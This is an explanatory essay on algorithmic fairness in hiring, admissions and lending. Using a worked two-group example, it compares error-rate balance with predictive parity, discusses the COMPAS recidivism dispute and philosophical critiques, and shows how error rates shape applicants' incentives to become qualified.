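# Error-rate balance in selecting applicants and its effect on their investment in skills

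## The selection problem and the quantities it involves

Error-rate balance is a fairness criterion for rules that accept or reject applicants, such as a hiring test, an admissions formula or a credit score. It requires that equally qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever group they belong to. A rival criterion, predictive parity, requires that accepted people be equally likely to be qualified whatever their group. Much of the research on such criteria treats the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants as fixed and examines only how well the rule sorts them. But people become qualified partly because they expect to benefit from it. If an employer's test leads it to turn away qualified people from one group more often than from another, this could affect that group's incentive to become qualified, or to apply at all.

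In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2022) compare computer scientists' work on fair algorithms with economists' work on employers who use group averages to infer what they cannot observe about an individual. They argue that error rates change how much an applicant gains by acquiring a skill. Unequal error rates may therefore produce a correlation between a person's group and whether that person applies for the job or acquires the skill. They add that an employer who does not care about group membership may be unaffected by this correlation. An unaffected employer would have little reason to look for it, so someone else may have to.

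### From the cost of qualifying to the decision

The selector is the employer, university or lender that accepts or rejects applicants, with or without an algorithm. Events happen in this order.

1. A person learns what it would cost to become qualified.
2. The person decides whether to pay that cost.
3. The person decides whether to apply.
4. Each applicant produces a signal, such as a test score, which tells the selector something about qualification but is noisy.
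5. The selector sees the signal and accepts or rejects the applicant.

Most of this timeline comes from Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), a model of how employers assign workers to better and worse jobs. Investing in skills might mean working hard at high school, or learning good manners and work habits. The signal might come from a test, an interview or a period of monitoring on the job. Workers decide whether to invest before they meet any employer, so they respond to the standard they expect to face. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) has the same order of events, with people deciding whether to acquire qualifications before anyone observes their features, as does Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026).

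Step 3, the decision to apply, is an addition to the models of Coate and Loury, who match workers with employers at random, and Penn and Patty, who go straight from the person's choice to the score. It matters because someone who expects a rejection can skip applying as well as training.

The models simplify step 2 a good deal. Coate and Loury count a worker as qualified only if the worker has invested, and in Penn and Patty's model the selector tries to predict the investment choice itself. In practice, some people pay for a course and fail it. The models also assume that investing changes the person and not just the score. Penn and Patty point out that most research on strategic responses to algorithms instead studies people who alter the features that a rule uses. Someone who learns the tricks of a test format may score better without being better at the job, in which case the number of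 qualified people does not change.

People can respond to a selection rule only if they can anticipate it and still have time to act. Penn and Patty think this order of events fits tax compliance and eligibility for benefits, but not past criminal history or a medical diagnosis, which incentives can no longer change. It fits hiring, admissions and lending to the extent that applicants know early enough what the selector will look for.

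### Two groups, one test

The numerical example used throughout has two groups, A and B, with 1,000 applicants each. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 250. All applicants take the same test. Scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 for unqualified applicants and mean 1.68 for qualified applicants, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The selector accepts anyone who scores at least 0.84.

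With those figures the selector accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Then:

- chance of acceptance if qualified = 1 − Φ(0.84 − 1.68) = Φ(0.84) ≈ 0.80
- chance of acceptance if unqualified = 1 − Φ(0.84) ≈ 0.20

The cut-off sits halfway between the two means, so a fifth of the qualified fall below it and a fifth of the unqualified land above it. A stricter selector could raise the cut-off to 1.28, which would reduce the acceptance rate from 20% to 10% for the unqualified and from 80% to about 66% for the qualified. When a test is noisy, moving the cut-off can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

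Both chances depend only on the test and the cut-off, not on how many people in a group are qualified. A and B face the same test and cut-off, so the 80% and the 20% hold in both. This generously assumes that one test works equally well for everybody. Patty and Penn cite the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. If people in one population hire tutors, take the exam several times and report only their best result, while people in another do not, the same score means different things in the two populations.

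Acceptance is worth 10,000 more to an applicant than rejection, in any currency. This difference is called the stakes. Only the difference affects behaviour, as Penn and Patty note, so the 10,000 could be a gain for the accepted, a loss for the rejected, or some of each. The example follows Coate and Loury in assuming that qualified and unqualified people value acceptance equally. This assumption suits a salaried job better than a loan, since a borrower who cannot repay may end up worse off than if the bank had refused.

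The groups differ in what it costs to become qualified. Costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12,000 in A and from 0 to 24,000 in B. For any sum up to 12,000, the share of A that could qualify for that sum or less is therefore twice the share of B. Penn and Patty count psychological and social burdens as costs, as well as fees. B's members might, for example, live further from a college or have fewer relatives who can lend them the money. Penn and Patty also allow for negative costs, meaning that some people would become qualified without any reward. The example has no such people, so if acceptance stopped depending on qualification, nobody in either group would have a reason to become qualified. The return to investing, which is what an applicant expects to gain by becoming qualified before subtracting the cost, links these cost figures to the 500 and the 250.

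### The two-by-two table

Every quantity used to compare A and B comes from one table, which sorts applicants by their true type and the selector's decision.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | True positives: 400 in A, 200 in B | False negatives: 100 in A, 50 in B | 500 in A, 250 in B |
| **Unqualified** | False positives: 100 in A, 150 in B | True negatives: 400 in A, 600 in B | 500 in A, 750 in B |
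| **Total** | 500 in A, 350 in B | 500 in A, 650 in B | 1,000 in each |

The rows record the true outcome, which is whether an applicant is qualified. For an employer, a qualified applicant is one who would do the job; for a university, one who would pass the course; and for a lender, one who would repay the loan. The selector cannot see the true outcome when deciding. The columns record the decision. A group is any set of applicants whom someone wants to compare with another set, for instance by sex or ethnicity. Each group gets its own counts.

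The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, here 50% in A and 25% in B. Other writers call it the prevalence or the qualification rate. Everyone in the example applies, so the base rate is the same among applicants as in the whole group. The two can differ when some people don't apply.

Two of the measures read along the rows. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the selector accepts:

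TPR = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

That is 400 out of 500 in A and 200 out of 250 in B, or 80% in both. Some authors report the false negative rate instead, which is one minus the TPR. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of a group's unqualified applicants whom the selector accepts:

FPR = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

Here the counts are 100 out of 500 in A and 150 out of 750 in B, which is 20% both times.

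Precision reads down the column of accepted applicants. It is the share of them who are qualified, and statisticians also call it the positive predictive value:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

In A, 400 of the 500 people who pass the test are qualified, or 80%. In B, 200 of the 350 who pass are qualified, or about 57%. The test has the same error rates in both groups, but the share is lower in B because B has more unqualified people, 20% of whom pass, and fewer qualified ones.

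The TPR is the chance that a qualified person is accepted, while precision is the chance that an accepted person is qualified. The two are easy to confuse, especially in group A, where both happen to be 80% because the base rate is one half and the false positive and false negative rates are equal. Patty and Penn remark that a qualified applicant may care most about the TPR and a firm most about precision, since each tends to look at the measure that is conditional on what it already knows.

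### What "positive" means

In the table, a positive decision is an acceptance, so a false positive benefits the applicant and harms the selector. Readers familiar with the debate over criminal risk scores will be used to the opposite. The table in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) treats a high-risk label as the positive, so a false positive harms a person who gets that label and does not reoffend.

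The best-known figures in the field follow the criminal-justice convention. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used records from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial score used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It counted any score above "low" as higher risk. Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 805 had such a score, a false positive rate of 45%. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, 349 of 1,488 had such a score, a rate of 23%.

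In terms of selection, a low-risk label corresponds to acceptance, and not reoffending corresponds to being qualified. The 805 people are then false negatives, qualified candidates who were rejected. The TPR is 55% for black defendants and 77% for white defendants. The FPR, now the share of reoffenders who were labeled low-risk, is 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The published false positive rate thus becomes the false negative rate, which is one minus the TPR, and the published false negative rate becomes the FPR. Precision has to be recalculated, because it now describes defendants labeled low-risk. ProPublica's 63% and 59% are the shares of higher-risk black and white defendants who reoffended. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 65% of black defendants and 71% of white defendants did not reoffend.

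Which decision is favourable depends on its consequences, even within criminal justice. Chouldechova mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a risk score in the US federal courts meant to direct people towards efforts to reduce their risk. A high score may therefore bring a benefit.

### Who makes these judgements, and in what order

Selectors choose the test and the cut-off, and so they set the error rates even if they never calculate them. Auditors calculate the error rates or a substitute for them. Regulators decide which numbers, if any, selectors must publish or keep within bounds.

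New York City regulates automated hiring tools under Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first law of its kind in the country. The detailed rules are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). An employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool and anyone with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit must report at least the selection rate of each sex and ethnic category and an impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any category.

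In the example, the selection rates are 50% for A and 35% for B, so the impact ratio for B is 0.70. An auditor can calculate these figures from the bottom row of the table without knowing which applicants were qualified. An audit that does only the minimum therefore gives no information about the TPR or the FPR. Calculating those rates requires every applicant's true outcome, including those of rejected applicants, which the selector may never learn.

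Colorado's newest law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers education, employment and lending, among other fields. It requires selectors, which it calls "deployers", to provide notices and explanations, and to offer rejected people human review where that is commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general enforces it. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the bill removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination created by a 2024 Colorado act. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, though another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, warned in May in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the company xAI might delay them. The statute's notice and review requirements leave the choice of which error rates to aim for to the selector.

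The order of the steps matters because most of them need a result from an earlier one. The first step is to decide whether to compare people who have the same true outcome or people who got the same decision, since this settles which rates have to match. The error rates and the stakes then determine the reward for becoming qualified. Comparing that reward with the costs gives a forecast of how many people in each group will qualify, and then of who will apply. The next step is to measure the error rates on real applicants and make them equal where they differ. In the example they are already equal and B still has half the base rate of A, so a selector or regulator who wants to close that gap has to change the rewards or the costs. The last step is to compare the forecasts with what people actually did. If they match poorly, the cost figures may need revising. Those are the hardest to get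 right, because applicants know their own costs and the selector does not.

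## Choosing whether to condition on the true outcome or on the decision

Error-rate balance compares how often the selector accepts applicants from different groups who are alike in whether they are qualified. Predictive parity compares how often applicants from different groups are qualified, among those who received the same decision.

The variable Y is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, D is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and G is the applicant's group. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the probability that a qualified applicant from group A is accepted. It conditions on the facts to the right of the bar.

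Error-rate balance consists of two equations:

- P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)
- P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first equation makes the true positive rates equal, and the second makes the false positive rates equal. Computer scientists often call the two together equalized odds, and the first alone equal opportunity.

Predictive parity, as Chouldechova defines it, is a single equation:

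- P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Conditioning on the decision means requiring equal precision, so that selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group. Some authors also require this of rejected applicants. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) calls this stronger version equal predictive value.

The TPR and the FPR are useful to applicants before the decision, when they have a fair idea of whether they are qualified and want to know their chance of acceptance. Precision is useful to the selector afterwards, when it knows whom it accepted but not how they will turn out. A qualified member of B cannot work out their chance of acceptance from the fact that 57% of B's accepted applicants are qualified.

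### Moving from one criterion to the other

The test in the example uses a single cut-off of 0.84. Both error rates are 20% in each group, so it satisfies error-rate balance, but its precision is 80% in group A and 57% in group B, so it fails predictive parity.

Suppose a regulator now demands predictive parity, and the selector has no better test. To bring precision in B up to 80%, accepted qualified people must outnumber accepted unqualified people by four to one. B has three unqualified applicants for every qualified one, so its TPR must be twelve times its FPR. That happens at a cut-off of about 1.76:

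- TPR in B = 1 − Φ(1.76 − 1.68) ≈ 0.47
- FPR in B = 1 − Φ(1.76) ≈ 0.04

The selector now accepts about 117 qualified and 29 unqualified members of B. An accepted person is equally likely to be qualified in either group, but a qualified member of B has a 47% chance of acceptance, compared with 80% for a qualified member of A. About 83 qualified people in B who would have been accepted under the common cut-off are now rejected.

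The selector could instead lower A's cut-off to about −0.65, which would reduce precision for A to 57%. It would then accept 99% of A's qualified applicants and 74% of its unqualified ones. Few employers would tolerate that, so in practice predictive parity would probably mean a higher cut-off for B.

### Why the two criteria rarely hold together

A better choice of cut-offs would not have avoided the conflict. Chouldechova gives an equation that ties together the base rate, precision and the two error rates, and it follows from the two-by-two table in a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate. As shares of the whole group, the accepted qualified people are TPR × p and the accepted unqualified people are FPR × (1 − p). So:

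precision = (TPR × p) ÷ [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among the accepted is then:

(1 − precision) ÷ precision = [FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ (TPR × p)

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

With the common cut-off, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 in A and 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.20 in B, as expected.

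If both criteria hold at once, the TPR, the FPR and precision are each the same in the two groups, which leaves p ÷ (1 − p) as the only term in the identity that could differ. If the FPR is above zero, that term must be the same too, so the base rates have to be equal. For example, if the TPR and precision are both 80% in each group, the identity gives an FPR of 20% in A and 6.7% in B. A test that worked better for B than for A could produce that combination, but the false positive rates would still be unequal.

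The exception is an FPR of zero. A selector who never accepts an unqualified person has a precision of 100% in every group, whatever the base rates. Writers on the subject usually call this exception perfect prediction, which is slightly stricter than predictive parity alone requires, since such a selector might still reject qualified people. If rejected people must also be equally likely to be qualified in both groups, the selector must predict perfectly.

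A selector can come close to the exception by accepting very few applicants. With a cut-off of 3 in both groups, the selector in the example would accept about 9% of qualified applicants and 0.1% of unqualified ones, and precision would be 99% in A and 96% in B. Error-rate balance would hold and predictive parity would nearly hold, but the selector would reject about nine out of ten qualified applicants.

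Before deciding, many selectors give each applicant a score, meant as the probability that the person is qualified. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that such scores can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within groups, which means that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do. The last two conditions correspond to equal error rates.

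The example shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people, the same in both groups. Then:

- in A, 0.50x + 0.50y = 0.50
- in B, 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.25

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person must score 0 and every qualified person must score 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can approximately meet the three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to an interviewer's judgement as much as to an algorithm.

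The argument about x and y used only one consequence of calibration, that average scores match base rates. Some philosophers have proposed replacing calibration with this weaker condition, base rate tracking. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that it also conflicts with equalized odds, except in trivial cases. But Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, describe another weakening of calibration, which they call Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds in non-trivial cases.

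### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

The impossibility results require calibration and equal error rates of the same thing, either the score or the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require calibration of the scores and equal error rates in the decisions made by applying one cut-off to everybody's score. Both requirements can often be met even when base rates differ.

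A set of decisions can come from calibrated scores and a shared cut-off if it meets two conditions in every group. Precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified, must be at least as high as the cut-off, and the share of rejected people who are qualified must be below it. The cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is for the selector. If a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong rejection, the selector accepts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified.

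The decisions in the example are consistent with a 50% cutoff. Among accepted people, 80% are qualified in A and 57% in B. Among rejected people, 20% are qualified in A and about 8% in B. A testing company could therefore score each member of A as 0.80 or 0.20 and each member of B as 0.57 or 0.08. These scores are calibrated, and an employer who accepts everyone scoring above 0.50 will accept 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups.

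The arrangement works only if the employer cannot see the original test results. A member of B who scores 0.9 on the test is about 27% likely to be qualified, but receives a score of 0.57 because the company has pooled that person with stronger candidates. An employer who knew the original result would reject the applicant. The arrangement also does not satisfy predictive parity. Precision is still 80% in one group and 57% in the other, and Reich and Vijaykumar say that predictive values must still differ. Their method reconciles equal error rates with calibrated scores. They applied it to COMPAS, the recidivism score from Broward County, and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also find that the method works in a wider range of cases when the data are more informative.

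### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS was about which of these comparisons to make. ProPublica compared error rates and found that 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had a higher-risk label, against 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. It concluded from this gap that the score was biased against black defendants, though the score did not use race as an input.

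Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong measures. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), the company argued for equal predictive values, which COMPAS achieved. Chouldechova found support for both sides' claims in the Broward County records. Predictive parity held when the cutoff between low and high risk was 4 or above on the ten-point scale, and the error rates differed at every cutoff. Some critics had said that ProPublica's cutoff was too low and that 7 would be more suitable, but the error rates still differed at 7.

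Chouldechova's identity accounts for most of this. In the criminal-justice convention, p is the share of defendants who reoffend (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants), and precision is the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who reoffend (63% and 59%). Among those who reoffended, 72% of black defendants and 52% of white defendants had a higher-risk label. With these figures, the identity gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, close to ProPublica's. Any score with roughly equal precision for the two groups would have had a gap in at least one error rate.

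Predictive parity covers only one of the two labels, which matters when applying these findings to hiring or lending. Chouldechova checked it among defendants labeled higher-risk, who correspond to rejected applicants. The gap between groups is slightly wider among defendants labeled lower-risk, who correspond to accepted applicants. Swapping the labels can therefore change how well a rule does on predictive parity, but it does not affect error-rate balance, which covers both kinds of mistake.

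Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending, which courts do not observe directly. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and so is every figure that depends on them. An employer who treats supervisors' ratings as the true outcome has the same problem. Conditioning on the decision does not avoid it, because calculating precision also requires the true outcome.

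### Belief and action

Hellman thinks that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while the error rates concern what to do, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat the two criteria as rival conceptions of fairness. One of Hellman's examples is a doctor who thinks it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat in the house, but recommends treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. Another is a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch. The juror should vote to acquit him in a criminal trial but to find him liable in a civil one. What to do depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence, and fairness is usually about what people do.

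Hellman observes that if an exam is less accurate for men than for women, we cannot tell from this alone whether men have a grievance, because the exam might be giving them marks that are too high. We also need to know which mistakes the exam makes, and we can learn that from the error rates.

The division is less clean than this suggests, because a selector acts on its beliefs. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a risk score on which an 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone with an 8 exposes those black defendants to a 40% chance of needless detention, against 20% for the white defendants. This unequal risk is a good reason to want calibrated scores, but a weaker reason to want predictive parity, which groups together everyone on the same side of the cut-off.

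Hellman does not endorse error-rate balance either, preferring to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. This ratio should be the same in each group if the selector weighs the two mistakes the same way for both. With the common cut-off, the two rates are equal within each group, so the ratio is 1 in both. Once the selector raises the cut-off for B to 1.76, the false negative rate in B is more than thirteen times the false positive rate, as if the selector hardly minded missing a qualified member of B.

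Hellman warns that an unequal ratio can mislead because it also depends on the base rates. It is therefore a reason to investigate but does not establish unfairness by itself. The data may be biased, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. A parole board that counts a prisoner's childhood abuse as a sign of risk adds to such a wrong, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Similarly, if members of B are less often qualified because they went to worse schools, a higher cut-off further disadvantages those who did qualify.

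### Whether unequal error rates give anyone a complaint

Long goes further and denies that unequal error rates are unfair at all. The central case is a teacher who marks the papers of two classes by the same standard. The first class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. Whenever the teacher gives a B, there is a 20% chance that the paper deserved an A. The teacher gives ten Bs in the first class, two of them wrongly, and twenty in the second, four of them wrongly. Of the students who deserved an A, 2 in 20 therefore get a B in the first class and 4 in 10 in the second.

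A student from the second class who wrongly gets a B might complain of having faced four times the risk of that error. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish to have been in the other class, because the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade. Long argues that if members of a group have no reason to prefer another group because of unequal error rates, they have no grounds to complain that those rates are unfair.

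This depends on the teacher ignoring which class a paper comes from. The selector in the example does consider group membership once the cut-offs are 0.84 for A and 1.76 for B. A qualified member of B who scores 1.2 would have been admitted as a member of A, and so has reason to prefer being in A. Long might say that the complaint is really about the cut-off, and Long's argument does allow objections to unfair cut-offs. But in the example, that objection would count against predictive parity, because it produced the second cut-off.

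The argument also assumes that the paper is already written. A student deciding how hard to work does not yet know what the paper will look like. If deserving students in the second class tend to write papers that the teacher underrates, the difference between 10% and 40% is a reasonable guide to their prospects. Long's case does not rule this out, because the claim is about what is fair to a student who has already handed in a paper.

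Long's second argument concerns what equal error rates would require. Suppose a city wants to give money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have a higher base rate of rearrest, so with a common cut-off, the city would give money to a larger share of the black defendants who would not have been rearrested than of other defendants who would not have been. To equalise these shares, it would have to set a stricter cut-off for black defendants and give fewer of them the money. Few people who want equal error rates for bail would welcome this. The example gives a good reason to ask whom each mistake hurts before equalising error rates. The argument is weaker for admissions or jobs, because acceptance is the benefit and the group with the lower base rate is usually the one that advocates want to protect.

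Many people feel that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. Long thinks this intuition comes from cases where the selector knows who is qualified. If an organiser knows that 50 men and 100 women are all suitable for a trip and has to leave out 30 of the 150, fairness calls for a lottery with the same odds for everybody. In any single decision, a selector who does not know who is suitable cannot run such a lottery, but can still estimate error rates from past applicants and choose cut-offs accordingly.

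Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. A high rate of needless detention may damage a whole neighbourhood, and other people may draw harmful conclusions from it. The effect of error rates on the incentive to become qualified would be another indirect reason to care about them.

### Coins and rooms

A different thought experiment has done most to turn philosophers against these criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and enters one of two rooms at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to predict heads whenever the label is above 0.5, whichever room the person is in, and Hedden considers this perfectly fair.

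In the first room, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In the second, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. Treat a prediction of heads as an acceptance:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
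| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The method fails both error-rate balance and predictive parity. So even when equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both criteria, a sensible rule may satisfy neither. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the method satisfies only calibration, which holds because a label means the same thing in both rooms. The example therefore does not support replacing error-rate balance with predictive parity.

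Hedden's conclusion is only about whether predictions are fair to individuals in virtue of their group. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, and that decisions based on a fair prediction may be unfair. Hedden also grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and no influence on how a coin lands, but holds that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness.

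Several replies dispute that last step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Lazar and Stone think a difference in how well a model works for two groups can matter because of the injustice behind it, though not in every imaginable world. It also reports Grant's point that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict success, so a reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood has trouble showing that they are reliable. This difficulty cannot arise in the coin example, because nobody in either room is a heads person until the coin lands. An applicant who has finished a course is already qualified when the selector looks at the test, and may know it.

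Calibration also has critics. According to the encyclopedia, Hu argues that a score cannot be calibrated for every possible grouping of people unless it is perfectly accurate, so an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing for every group. COMPAS, for example, was about equally well calibrated for black and white defendants, but Corbett-Davies and Goel show that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased, and sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

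Calibrated scores can also allow plain discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postal district alone. If black and white applicants within a district default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in districts with many defaults. An auditor who compared the acceptance rates of creditworthy black and white applicants would have a good chance of noticing the discrimination.

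### How risk varies within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel's more general objection to both criteria explains Hedden's result. An error rate is an average over everyone in a group with the same true outcome, including people far from the margin between acceptance and rejection. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Hedden's first room held mostly clear cases and the second mostly doubtful ones, so the same method made more mistakes in the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel think that fairness concerns the margin itself, so the selector should hold everyone to the same minimum probability of being qualified.

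In the example, the odds that a person with test score s is qualified are [p ÷ (1 − p)] × exp[1.68 × (s − 0.84)]. At a score of 0.84 the second factor is 1, so the borderline applicant is 50% likely to be qualified in A and only 25% likely in B. An employer who wanted every selected applicant to be at least 50% likely to be qualified would need a cut-off of about 1.49 for B. The table compares this rule with the two criteria, keeping A's cut-off at 0.84.

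| | Cut-off | TPR | FPR | Precision | Borderline applicant's chance of being qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.84 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| **B, error-rate balance** | 0.84 | 80% | 20% | 57% | 25% |
| **B, same probability as A** | 1.49 | 57% | 7% | 74% | 50% |
| **B, predictive parity** | 1.76 | 47% | 4% | 80% | 61% |

Requiring the same probability of being qualified from everyone satisfies neither error-rate balance nor predictive parity. Compared with that rule, error-rate balance is more lenient towards B and predictive parity is harsher. A company that accepts a member of A with a 55% chance of being qualified but rejects a member of B with the same chance would struggle to defend itself by pointing to equal precision.

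Departing from a single probability cut-off can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the Broward County records to estimate each defendant's risk of violent reoffending, and suppose that a court detains anyone whose risk is above 25%. To detain equal shares of the black and white defendants who would not reoffend, the court would have to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. It would then detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants who posed a greater risk. If the victims of violence mostly live in the same communities as the offenders, much of the harm would fall on black communities.

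They also show that equalizing one error rate does not guarantee equally good information about each group. When they made the risk estimates for black defendants less accurate, the share of black non-reoffenders above the cut-off fell, but it matched the share for white non-reoffenders only when the estimates were barely better than chance. Error-rate balance offers some protection because it also compares the defendants who did reoffend, and the share of black reoffenders above the cut-off fell too.

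Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same standard. Under error-rate balance in the example, members of A and B need the same score on the same test. Under the rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel favour, they need the same probability of being qualified, so a member of B has to score higher to make up for the other members of B who are not qualified. Many people would call the first rule equal treatment and the second a penalty for belonging to B. The employer can answer that under the first rule it would knowingly accept people who are only 25% likely to do the job. Neither description is wrong, and we cannot use the statistics to choose between them.

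Corbett-Davies and Goel say that a single probability cutoff may be the wrong rule when equilibrium effects outweigh the immediate costs and benefits of each decision. They suggest that a bank could bring about a better distribution of wealth over time if its lending standards varied by group. Their case for a single cutoff takes the spread of risk within each group as given, but that spread changes if the rule affects how many people become qualified.

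### Matching the comparison to the purpose

These arguments give good reason to think that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but they don't show that the TPR and the FPR are the wrong figures for describing an applicant's prospects. A person deciding whether to train is choosing whether to be qualified, and the two rates are the chances of acceptance with and without the qualification. A regulator who wants training to improve those chances equally in both groups should therefore condition on the true outcome. Comparing precision would not reveal the problem in the last row of the table, where precision is 80% in both groups but a qualified member of B is little more than half as likely to be accepted as a qualified member of A.

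Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. That is a reason to check how applicants respond to the rates, and to look at everything else that affects their prospects, such as whether they hear about the job.

Conditioning on the decision makes more sense when other people will treat acceptance as a sign of competence. A selector wants high precision but has little reason of its own to want equal precision across groups (predictive parity). But suppose a university admits students, or a firm hires engineers, with the common cut-off of 0.84. Outsiders who know the figures will trust an accepted member of A more than an accepted member of B, because 80% of those accepted from A are qualified, compared with 57% from B. They cannot tell B's 200 qualified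 accepted members from its 150 unqualified ones, so they will trust the qualified ones less too.

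## Calculating what an applicant gains by becoming qualified

A person who knows the true and false positive rates, the stakes and the cost of training can work out whether training pays.

### The condition for investing

Let r be the stakes and c a person's cost of becoming qualified. On average:

- someone who qualifies can expect r × TPR − c
- someone who does not qualify can expect r × FPR

Qualifying is the better choice if r × TPR − c is greater than r × FPR, which rearranges to:

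c < r × (TPR − FPR)

The right-hand side is the return to investing. In the example it is 10,000 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 6,000 in both groups, so anyone who can qualify for less than 6,000 does so. The cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 12,000 in A and from 0 to 24,000 in B, so half of A and a quarter of B qualify. These are the 500 and 250 qualified applicants in the two-by-two table.

The false positive rate must be subtracted when calculating the gain from training, because an applicant who doesn't train may still be selected by mistake. If selection is worth 10,000 and an applicant's chance of it is 80% with training and 20% without, training raises the expected reward from 2,000 to 8,000, a gain of 6,000. An applicant whose training would cost 7,000 is therefore better off not training, with an expected 2,000 instead of 1,000. Leaving out the false positive rate would make training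 seem worthwhile, since 8,000 is more than 7,000.

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* derives the same condition for job applicants and for students applying to college. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) uses the word "incentives" for the gap between the two rates. Penn and Patty go one step further and write the base rate as a function of the gap. If H(x) is the share of a group whose cost is x or less, then:

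base rate = H[r × (TPR − FPR)]

The impossibility results took each group's base rate as given. In this formula it depends on the selector's rule.

The calculation treats a 60-percentage-point increase in the chance of receiving 10,000 as equivalent to a certain 6,000. People who would have to borrow for the course might want a larger return before taking the risk. The calculation also leaves out the cost of applying, which affects who applies.

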